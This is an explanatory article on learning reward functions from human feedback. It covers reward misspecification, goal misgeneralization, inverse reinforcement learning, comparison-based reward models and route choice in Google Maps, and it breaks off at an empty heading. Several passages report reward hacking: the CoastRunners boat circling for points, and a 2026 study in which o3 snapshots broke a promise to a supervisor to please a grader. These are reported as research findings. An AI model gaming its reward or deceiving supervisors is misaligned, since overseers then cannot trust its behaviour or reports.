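# Learning reward and utility functions for artificial agents from human feedback

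## What it means to learn a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an artificial agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and the reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. Usually a programmer writes the rule. In reward learning, an algorithm infers it from evidence about what people want, such as a recording of someone doing the task, a judgement that one attempt was better than another, a correction, or an attempt to switch the agent off. Engineers use this approach for robots and for the language models behind chatbots. Some of the mathematics predates both uses, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces it to models of how people tell sensations apart and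 how they choose between forms of city transport.

### States, actions and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the agent's present situation and its action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set it out like this. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states and takes one of a finite number of actions. The dynamics give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to that step. A discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, and the return of a course of events is the discounted sum

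$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a penalty ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same penalty now.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Both the policy and the dynamics can be random, so policies are compared by their average, or expected, return. $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s, a)$ is its expected return if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return, and the regret of any other policy is the difference between that return and its own.

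A delivery robot can take three routes to its owner's door. On route A, it arrives in 2 minutes but tramples one flowerbed. Routes B and C take 5 and 4 minutes, and the robot tramples no flowerbeds on either. The owner's true reward is −1 per minute and −5 per trampled flowerbed. The trips are short enough to ignore discounting, so the returns are −7 for A, −5 for B and −4 for C. A robot that picks its route at random has an expected return of about −5.33. The best policy is always to take C, so picking at random has a regret of about 1.33.

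The owner's reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of behaviour (here minutes and flowerbeds) and a weight is how much it counts:

$$r(\text{route}) = w_1 \times \text{minutes} + w_2 \times \text{flowerbeds}, \qquad w_1 = -1,\; w_2 = -5$$

Learning the reward then means learning two numbers. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a similar toy world, where a robot crosses a room with a rug in it and the three weights are for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. But if the owner also minds noise and nobody made noise a feature, no choice of weights will capture that. Larger systems often replace hand-picked features with a reward model, a neural network that predicts the reward directly from the behaviour.

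### Why not write the reward by hand?

With two features, the reward looks easy to write down, and sometimes it is. The standard example of how it can go wrong is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI used to test its learning algorithms. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would track the players' aim well enough, and trained an agent to maximize it.

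The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

The learning algorithm worked correctly here, but the score it was given was only a proxy for what the researchers wanted. OpenAI explained that designers often use imperfect but easily measured proxies because stating the real aim exactly is difficult or infeasible. If the delivery robot's engineer made the same mistake and rewarded only speed, the robot would take route A every day. The engineer could add a penalty for flowerbeds, but would have to think of each thing the robot should avoid, including garden hoses and the sleeping dog.

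People who could never list all this can still demonstrate it. Nearly anyone playing CoastRunners would have tried to finish the race, so OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or ratings, and guessed that a very small number of ratings might have kept the boat from circling. It also noted that inferring a reward from data can introduce its own errors. For example, an algorithm might learn from many racing games that driving off the road does little harm, and assume the same in a setting where it does great harm.

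### Reward, utility, value estimates and what the agent pursues

The phrase "the agent's reward" can mean at least four things: the reward that trains the agent, a person's utility function, the agent's learned estimate of future reward, or whatever the trained agent actually pursues. All four can differ in a single system.

The training reward is a stream of numbers that an algorithm uses to adjust the policy. It need not play any part after training. As *Two notions of a goal* points out, an agent whose training ends at deployment then acts without further adjustment.

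A utility function describes preferences. If a person's preferences are complete (of any two options, the person can rank them) and transitive (whoever prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A), then, as Zeng and colleagues explain, one can give each option a number so that the preferred option always has the higher one. Where outcomes are uncertain, the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* weights the utility $u(x_i)$ of each possible outcome by the probability $p(E_i)$ of the event that brings it about:

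$$EU = \sum_i p(E_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Expected utility theory then ranks gambles by this number. The Alignment Forum entry *Utility function* explains that an agent pursuing chocolate ice cream wants the chocolate, not utility, which only measures how strongly the agent pursues chocolate compared with other things. Doubling every utility does not change the ranking. Reward learning tries to build a training reward that matches a person's utility function. In the robot example, the two match by stipulation, since the owner's utility for a trip is the trip's return.

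An estimate of future reward is a forecast. Suppose the trampling on route A happens in the second minute. The first minute of A then earns −1, the same as the first minute of C, although the robot is heading for a total of −7 on A and −4 on C. Many algorithms train a network, the critic, to make such forecasts, and a second part, the actor, to choose actions. The critic's forecasts can be badly wrong even when the reward function is right.

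The goal an agent ends up pursuing can differ from the reward function it was trained on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

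The critic was also wrong, but in a different way. It gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was in sight. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An agent that followed its critic would have stayed beside the wall, where the values were highest, but this one ran through it in all 114 cases. So the reward was for coins, the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the agent's behaviour amounted to moving right.

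Whereas the CoastRunners boat earned a high score on a bad reward function, the CoinRun agent earned a low score on a good one. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Saying that an agent "pursues" something is shorthand for saying that it behaves as though it were maximising some reward. Several rewards may fit the same behaviour, which also makes it hard to infer a person's reward from what the person does.

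Researchers disagree about how far an agent can come to pursue the training reward itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this does not happen by default. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. In an agent learning to put rubbish in a bin, those computations concern rubbish and bins, so the agent comes to pursue goals about rubbish and bins. Training selects for high reward, but this does not show that the agent will pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies it. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that care chiefly about fitness.

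Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that for an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world, "do what I expect to earn reward" will tend to outperform "complete the task", so training should drift towards it. Training would avoid this drift only if reward and task completion never diverged in practice, which Christiano thought a very strong condition. The researcher Steve Byrnes suggested the weaker claim that such agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

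More recent evidence favours the weaker claim. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 language model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They further trained some copies of each snapshot on invented documents in which the grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) rewards finishing the task, and others on documents in which it rewards honesty. The models then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 percent of the time after training on the task-completion documents and 9 percent after training on the honesty documents. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so sensitivity to the grader grew during training.

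This result makes it hard to assume that a model trained on a good reward will pursue what the reward was meant to represent, but it does not fully refute Turner. The test cannot distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. Turner had also explicitly left language models, which are trained on a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins, for later analysis.

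### From a choice to a reward

Every method of reward learning combines a signal from people, a choice model that links the signal to a reward, and a way of favoring some of the rewards that could explain the signal over others.

Jeon and colleagues propose treating whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options. If the owner walks route C herself, that is a demonstration, and the options are all the routes she could have walked. If she watches recordings of A and B and picks B, the options are those two recordings. If she switches the robot off as it nears the flowerbed, she has chosen stopping it over letting it continue. A hand-written reward is also a choice, among the rewards the designer could have written. The designer chose it with certain situations in mind, and it can be trusted only in those. The weakness of this approach is that the learner often has to guess the options.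 If the gate on route A was locked that morning, the owner's walk along C doesn't show how she feels about flowers.

The choice model used most is the Boltzmann choice rule. For options $c$ in a set $\mathcal{C}$ and a reward function $r$,

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Better options are exponentially more likely, though worse ones still happen. The number $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature, a term from physics. At a high temperature the choices are close to random, and as the temperature falls towards zero the person almost always takes the best option. For the owner's three routes the rule gives:

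| Temperature ($1/\beta$) | Route A (−7) | Route B (−5) | Route C (−4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.0% | 34.2% | 37.8% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 25.9% | 70.5% |
| 0.2 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

When the choice is a single action within a longer task, $Q$, the expected return of that action under the best policy, replaces $r$.

Zeng and colleagues present a derivation of this formula in which the person perceives each option's reward plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the formula for two options follows exactly. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming only that the person settles for a good enough option on average. Neither derivation shows that real people choose this way.

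The choice model alone does not determine a reward function because, as Zeng and colleagues note, there is generally no single one that best fits a set of comparisons. If the person never errs, for example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since every option is tied for best. Each method therefore needs a way to favour some candidates over others. This can be a restriction, such as allowing only weighted sums of two features, or a prior, which assigns each candidate a probability before any evidence comes in.

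Suppose the robot considers two possibilities, that the owner's weight on flowerbeds is −5 or that it is 0, and gives them even odds. It then sees her take route C. At temperature 1, she would make that choice with a probability of 70.5 percent if she cares about flowerbeds and 11.4 percent if she doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the robot should now be 86 percent sure that she cares. If it had started out 10 percent sure, it would have reached 41 percent. With even odds and a temperature of 10, it would have reached only 54 percent, because such a noisy choice is weak evidence. The result depends on the robot's starting odds, the assumed temperature and the owner's choice of route, and the robot observes only the last of these.

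Real problems are larger, and one question is how to infer a reward at all when a robot arm can follow more paths than anyone could list and the signal may be only a thumbs-up. Another is what remains uncertain even with unlimited evidence. If an owner never errs and always takes C, we learn that a flowerbed is worth at least two minutes to her, but she would take the same walks whether it was worth five minutes or fifty. Finally, two weights are enough for the owner's deliveries, but people also care about fairness, privacy and their friends, and it is much less clear whether a few basic signals would be enough to recover those values.

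## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A robot can record the route its owner walks to her door, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such records. The algorithm is given the states, the actions and usually the dynamics, and it searches for a reward that would explain what the person did. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace one branch of this work to Rudolf Kálmán, who asked in 1964 when a linear control system is optimal.

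Imitation learning copies the policy and infers no reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded pair of a state $s_i$ and an action $a_i$ as a labelled example. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe it as a search for the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely:

$$\pi_{BC} = \arg\max_\pi \sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

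A delivery robot trained by behavioral cloning turns left at the gate because its owner turned left there, but it has no estimate of a flowerbed's value.

### When a reward is worth the extra work

Inferring a reward is slow because most methods have to solve the planning problem again every time they adjust their estimate. It is useful, though, when the agent will meet situations that the demonstrations don't cover. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where following an expert's path would fail because the traffic is different each time, but the expert's trade-off between speed and safe distance still applies.

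Rawat and Rust describe a more drastic case from 2018 experiments by Fu and colleagues. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk by adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to distinguish the ant's behaviour from the expert's while the ant learns to make the two harder to tell apart. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, the ant failed completely. An ant could develop a new crawling gait when it was trained with a reward that a related method had extracted from demonstrations.

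Inferring a reward can also let the agent do better than the person. At temperature 1, the owner takes route A on about 3.5 percent of trips, B on 26 percent and C on 70.5 percent, for an average return of −4.36. A robot that copies her perfectly also averages −4.36 and tramples as many flowers as she does. A robot that infers her weights and plans with them takes C every time and gets a return of −4.

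Copying may be enough if the robot will only face the same trips as its owner and she is good at them. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, worked out what each approach has to assume. In their setting, an expert answers questions, and each answer earns a reward between 0 and 1. A maths question can have millions of correct solutions, but the learner sees only the one the expert wrote. The learner succeeds if its average reward on new questions from the same source is at most slightly below the expert's, even if it doesn't recover the reward function.

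The learner can assume that the expert's policy belongs to some limited set $\Pi$, or it can assume only that the reward belongs to a limited set $\mathcal{R}$ and let the expert choose among correct answers in any way. Joshi and colleagues show that the assumption about the reward is strictly weaker when the expert is always right. For example, if there are ten questions with five correct answers each, and experts pick evenly from one or more favourite correct answers to each question, there are 31 possible sets of favourites per question. This gives about 820 trillion different policies, all compatible with a single reward function.

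Behaviour cloning works well when the set of candidate policies $\Pi$ is small. After $m$ demonstrations by an expert who is always right, it falls short of the expert by roughly $\log|\Pi|/m$. It can fail when only the set of candidate rewards $\mathcal{R}$ is small. Suppose one of these rewards counts every answer as correct. A policy that repeats the expert's answers to the old questions and writes nonsense for new ones is optimal under that reward and fits the data perfectly. Joshi and colleagues give a different algorithm that falls short by roughly $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$, however many correct answers there are. Cloning therefore suits demonstrators with simple habits, while assumptions about the reward are more useful when a good answer is easier to describe than the demonstrator's behaviour. Both guarantees cover only matching the expert on questions of the same kind as those demonstrated.

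### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by characterising every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the derivation. Let $r$ be a list of the unknown rewards, one per state, and let the matrix $P_a$ hold the dynamics of action $a$, that is, the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is called $a^*$. The values of the states under the expert's policy are then

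$$v = r + \gamma P_{a^*} v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = (I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states, so $P_{a^*}v$ must be at least as large as $P_a v$ in every state. Substituting for $v$ gives

$$(P_{a^*} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every other action } a$$

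This gives one inequality for each state and each alternative action, and $r$ is the only unknown. But $r = 0$ always satisfies them all, and so does any reward that is the same in every state, because the agent then receives the same reward wherever it goes. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and regarded it as a key issue for all their algorithms.

The robot's case is simple enough to compare whole routes. One morning roadworks close route C, and the owner takes B (5 minutes) rather than A (2 minutes and a flowerbed). If she chose the better route, then

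$$5w_1 \ge 2w_1 + w_2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_2 \le 3w_1$$

If each minute has a weight of −1, the flowerbed's weight is −3 or lower. At exactly −3 she would have had no preference, so we can infer from her choice only that a flowerbed matters more to her than three minutes.

To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell favoured rewards that are zero in most states and under which the expert's action beats the next best one by a wide margin. In Zhu and colleagues' formulation, the algorithm maximises the sum of the margins over all states minus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards, with a cap on the size of any reward. Ordinary linear programming can solve this problem.

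Applied to the robot's two weights, this recipe gives a definite answer that depends little on the owner's preferences. If a minute has weight −1 and a flowerbed has weight $-f$, the margin of B over A is $f - 3$, and the flowerbed adds $\lambda f$ to the penalty on large weights. The best $f$ is therefore the largest the cap allows if $\lambda$ is below 1, and exactly 3 if $\lambda$ is above 1. The recipe gives the right answer only when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the cap is 5.

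The method can do better when given more behaviour. Zhu and colleagues gave it the complete optimal policy for a 16-by-16 grid, and it recovered a reward in 1.65 seconds. This reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean they were proportional, and a random reward would score about 0). The same action was optimal under both rewards in 94 percent of states. But if the expert switches between conflicting goals, zero may be the only reward that satisfies every inequality.

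### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng showed that a robot can perform as well as the expert without ever learning the right weights. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features $\phi$, and define a policy's feature expectations as the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

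Because the reward is a weighted sum, the expected return is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Now suppose the robot finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$. For any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1,

$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of such a $w$ is at most 1. The bound covers every permitted $w$, including the true one, so it applies even if the true $w$ is unknown. The owner who errs at temperature 1 averages 4.19 minutes and 0.035 flowerbeds per trip. A robot with the same averages gets the same return as she does, whether one flowerbed counts as much as five minutes or fifty.

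The algorithm alternates between guessing weights and planning. It starts with any policy, finds weights under which the expert does better than the policies found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the gap is small. The simpler of two versions, applied to an owner who always takes C, goes like this:

1. The robot starts with route A, whose features are 2 minutes and 1 flowerbed. The owner's are 4 and 0. The difference gives the first weights, +2 per minute and −1 per flowerbed. Under these the robot enjoys long walks, and its best route is B.
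2. By mixing A and B the robot can average 4.1 minutes and 0.3 flowerbeds, which is as close to the owner as these two routes allow. The remaining difference gives new weights, −0.1 per minute and −0.3 per flowerbed. The best route is now C, which matches the owner exactly, and the algorithm stops.

The robot has copied the owner perfectly, even though it treats crossing a flowerbed as equal to three extra minutes of travel instead of the owner's five. This does no harm until the available routes change. If a new shortcut saved four minutes but crossed one flowerbed, a robot planning with those weights would take it, and the owner wouldn't.

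Abbeel and Ng also bound the number of demonstrations the robot needs. With $k$ features, $m$ demonstrations are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert with probability $1 - \delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

With two features and a discount of 0.9, about 1,750 demonstrations guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, a return within 1 of the expert's, on a scale where the highest possible return is 10. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger town would not require more walks. If the owner cares about something outside the features, such as noise, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how much the owner cares about it.

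### Keeping many rewards in play

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, doesn't choose a single reward. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the method uses the Boltzmann choice rule to update a prior over reward functions in light of the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$:

$$P(r \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; P(r) \prod_i \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_r(s_i, a_i))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_r(s_i, a'))}$$

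Here $Q_r$ is $Q$ for the best policy under reward $r$. There are usually too many possible rewards to list, so a program samples from this distribution.

Suppose the robot gives equal odds to flowerbed weights of 0, −5 and −50, and then watches the owner take route C ten times at temperature 1. This practically rules out a weight of 0, but leaves −5 at 41 percent and −50 at 59 percent, because an owner with the higher penalty would take C slightly more often. On the eleventh trip she cuts across the flowerbed. Someone with a weight of −50 would almost never do that, so this one trip separates the two weights better than the previous ten did, and the robot becomes nearly certain of −5. The inference is reliable only if the choice model is accurate.

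The Bayesian view also shows that the margin method in effect assumes a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards that are mostly zero. Rawat and Rust report Ramachandran and Amir's result that Ng and Russell's solution is the single most probable reward under this prior.

### Maximum entropy

Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed another answer in 2008. Many policies can match the expert's feature totals, and they chose the most random one, the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes the least beyond the data. When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, this leads to a Boltzmann rule over whole paths $\tau$:

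$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot \phi(\tau))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(w \cdot \phi(\tau'))$$

The weights are then the ones that make the demonstrations most likely. For $N$ demonstrated paths, the average log-likelihood and its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, are

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w \cdot \phi(\tau_i) - \log Z(w), \qquad \nabla L(w) = \bar\phi_{\text{demo}} - E_w[\phi]$$

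The gradient is the expert's average feature totals minus the model's. It is zero at the maximum, so the two match there, as Abbeel and Ng required. This method also selects a single set of weights, whereas Abbeel and Ng's could stop at any set that produced this match.

With both weights at zero, the model takes each of the robot's three routes equally often and averages 3.67 minutes and 0.33 flowerbeds per trip. The owner averages 4.19 minutes and 0.035 flowerbeds, so the first adjustment penalises flowerbeds but rewards extra minutes. As the flowerbed penalty grows, route A becomes rare. Routes B and C alone would average 4.5 minutes, which is longer than the owner's average, so the weight on minutes turns negative. With enough trips, the weights settle at −1 for minutes and −5 for flowerbeds.

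The frequencies show why. The owner takes C 2.7 times as often as B, so under this rule C's return is higher by 1, and C is one minute shorter. She takes B 7.4 times as often as A, so B's return is higher by 2 even though B takes three minutes longer. A flowerbed must therefore lower the return by as much as five extra minutes would. If the owner never erred, the algorithm's weights would grow without limit. The calculation also requires a known temperature, because weights of −2 and −10 at temperature 2 would produce the same frequencies.

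For longer tasks no one can list every path. If the states are few enough, the algorithm works backwards from the goal instead, using

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma E[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp(Q(s,a))$$

and chooses action $a$ with probability $\exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$. A forward pass then computes the feature totals that this policy would collect, and the weights move along the gradient. Ordinary planning would use the largest $Q$ where this formula has the log of a sum, and the difference affects the predictions. Imagine a fork where one street leads straight home and the other enters a park with two equally good paths. The Bayesian method described above uses ordinary planning, so it gives each street half the traffic and each park path a quarter. Maximum entropy gives all three ways home a third each.

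When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 version counts the randomness of the world as part of the entropy, which biases the model towards risky actions. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010. A robot arm needs a further approximation because its range of movements is continuous. Rawat and Rust describe Guided Cost Learning, a 2016 method that replaces the hand-picked features with a neural network and estimates the gradient from a sample of reweighted paths.

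### The same model in economics

Economists had already derived nearly the same formulas in a different way. John Rust developed dynamic discrete choice in 1987 from Daniel McFadden's earlier work on single choices. The method assumes that people always choose what is best for them, but that the economist can't see all their reasons. The payoff of an action is $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where the person knows the shock $\varepsilon(a)$ and the economist doesn't. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities again follow the Boltzmann rule, and the planning equation contains the same log of a sum.

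Rust's way of estimating the reward has an outer loop that tries out parameters and an inner loop that solves the whole planning problem for each trial. It keeps the parameters that make the observed choices most likely. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a shortcut. At temperature 1, the frequencies with which people choose two actions in the same state reveal the difference in their values directly:

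$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

An economist can therefore estimate the frequencies first and avoid solving the planning problem over and over.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that a model of a person who chooses partly at random is equivalent to a model of a person who has hidden reasons. When the shocks have mean zero and the scales match, the same reward produces the same policy and the same distribution of recorded behaviour in both models, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

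It still matters whether the owner's trips along A and B were slips or had reasons the robot couldn't see. If they were slips, her average return is −4.36, and a robot that always takes C improves on it by 0.36. If she had reasons, such as a phone call she had to get home for, her average payoff with those reasons included is −3.65, and the robot does 0.35 worse than she would have done herself. The earlier claim that a robot can outperform its demonstrator therefore depends on treating those trips as slips.

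Economists mostly infer rewards to predict what people will do under rules that don't exist yet. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied little, so there was little past data from which to predict the effect of cutting it. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

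A simulation like this could be wrong in ways no one would notice, but some predictions of this kind have passed a direct test. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), whose model used only control-group data from a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

### Route choice in Google Maps

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is described in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Barnes, Abueg and colleagues used 110 million recorded trips to infer what drivers want, on a road network with 200 million states. Their largest reward model had 360 million parameters, and training it took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor, split across many machines.

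Google's researchers chose to learn a reward rather than a policy because every trip has its own destination. A policy would have to specify which way to turn at each junction for each possible destination. With a reward, Google can compute one number per road segment in advance, store it, and run a fast search for the best route when someone requests one.

The baseline system picked the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The learned reward improved on its accuracy by a relative 15.9 percent for cars and 24.1 percent for mopeds and other two-wheelers. For cars worldwide, the share of trips on which the recommended route exactly matched the driver's rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent.

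Barnes and colleagues also combined the older methods in one algorithm. It applies the maximum entropy rule to the driver's next $H$ decisions and assumes the driver takes the single best path after that. The algorithm becomes a margin method when $H$ is 0, the Bayesian method when $H$ is 1, and full maximum entropy when $H$ has no limit. Setting $H$ to 10 gave the best accuracy and made training 70 percent faster than with maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that drivers may plan this way, weighing all the nearby options and approximating the rest. But the choice of algorithm mattered much less than the flexibility of the reward. In nine test cities, going from a simple weighted sum to the largest model raised exact matches for cars from 45.5 to 50.3 percent, while the new algorithm's advantage over the next best was only 0.4 percent.

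Some of the rewards the model learned corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model gave that segment a large positive reward that cancelled the error. This improved the directions, but anyone who read the reward as a measure of preference would wrongly conclude that drivers like roads with gates. The rewards were also partly specific to the training region, since a model trained on one region predicted routes less well in others.

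### Language models

Text generation fits the same framework. Sun and van der Schaar treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The dynamics are known exactly, since each token is added to the end of the text. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300, and a lower $\gamma$ favours the shorter one. Only the reward is missing. Programs can check the answers to many mathematics and coding tasks, but no simple rule measures how helpful a reply is or how good a summary is.

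Developers commonly train language models on answers written by experts, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. This is behaviour cloning, because it trains the model to make the experts' answers as likely as possible. Joshi and colleagues argue that this is usually the wrong target, since a user wants one good answer and doesn't care whether the model reproduces the range of ways experts would phrase it. Their result suggests modelling what makes an answer good instead. The amount of data this requires depends on $\log|\mathcal{R}|$, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible reward models. If the reward model has $N$ parameters of 32 bits each, $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is at most $32N$, so the data needed depends on the size of the reward model and not on the number of acceptable answers.

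Sun and van der Schaar use "inverse reinforcement learning" broadly, for any method that builds the missing reward from human data and then trains the language model on that reward. The advantage over cloning is that the model can write answers that no expert wrote and receive a score for each one. For chatbots, though, the human data is mostly people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

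## Inferring a reward from comparisons and other feedback

People can often tell which of two attempts is better even when they couldn't do the task themselves, such as writing a sonnet or steering a six-legged robot across a room. Comparisons therefore work for tasks that nobody can demonstrate. Each comparison carries less information than a demonstration, because it ranks only two options, while a demonstration ranks one option above all the others.

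### From percentages to weights

With two options, the Boltzmann choice rule simplifies. Dividing its top and bottom by $\exp(\beta\, r(C))$ gives

$$P(C \succ B) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(C))}{\exp(\beta\, r(C)) + \exp(\beta\, r(B))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta[r(C) - r(B)])} = \sigma(\beta[r(C) - r(B)])$$

where $C \succ B$ means that the person picks C, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap in Elo points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Solving for the difference gives

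$$\beta[r(C) - r(B)] = \log \frac{P(C \succ B)}{1 - P(C \succ B)}$$

Suppose the owner watches many pairs of recordings and picks C over B 73 percent of the time and B over A 88 percent of the time. At temperature 1, this implies that C's return is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 2 higher than A's. These differences match the ones the robot inferred from how often she walked each route, so the reward is again −1 for a minute and −5 for a flowerbed.

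We can also use these numbers to predict a comparison she hasn't made yet. C's reward should be 3 higher than A's, so she should pick C 95 percent of the time. If she picked C only 80 percent of the time over many trials, no reward function would fit all three figures, and the choice model would be wrong.

Precise estimates require many answers. After 100 comparisons of C with B, a 95 percent confidence interval for the choice probability runs from about 64 to 82 percent, so the penalty for a minute could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5. As before, if the temperature is unknown, the answers determine only the ratio of the two penalties. That ratio is enough to choose her routes, but not to weigh her wishes against a neighbour's.

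Nobody can solve for a neural network's parameters by hand like this, so an algorithm adjusts them step by step to reduce a loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard loss for language models. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, a reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -E\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

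The temperature is fixed at 1 here because the network can learn the scale of its scores. Training on a comparison raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers the score of the rejected one. The gradient on each score has a magnitude equal to the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer, which is 0.05 if the preferred answer already scores 3 higher and 0.95 if it scores 3 lower. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

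The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that people can rank any two options. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, point out that someone comparing a fast drive with a safe one may refuse to choose, and that this refusal shows where the person's aims conflict. In their model, people can prefer either option, call them equal or call them incomparable, and "incomparable" becomes more likely the more the objectives disagree. This makes training harder. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a convex loss (one with no false minima where training can get stuck).

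### Backflips from 900 comparisons

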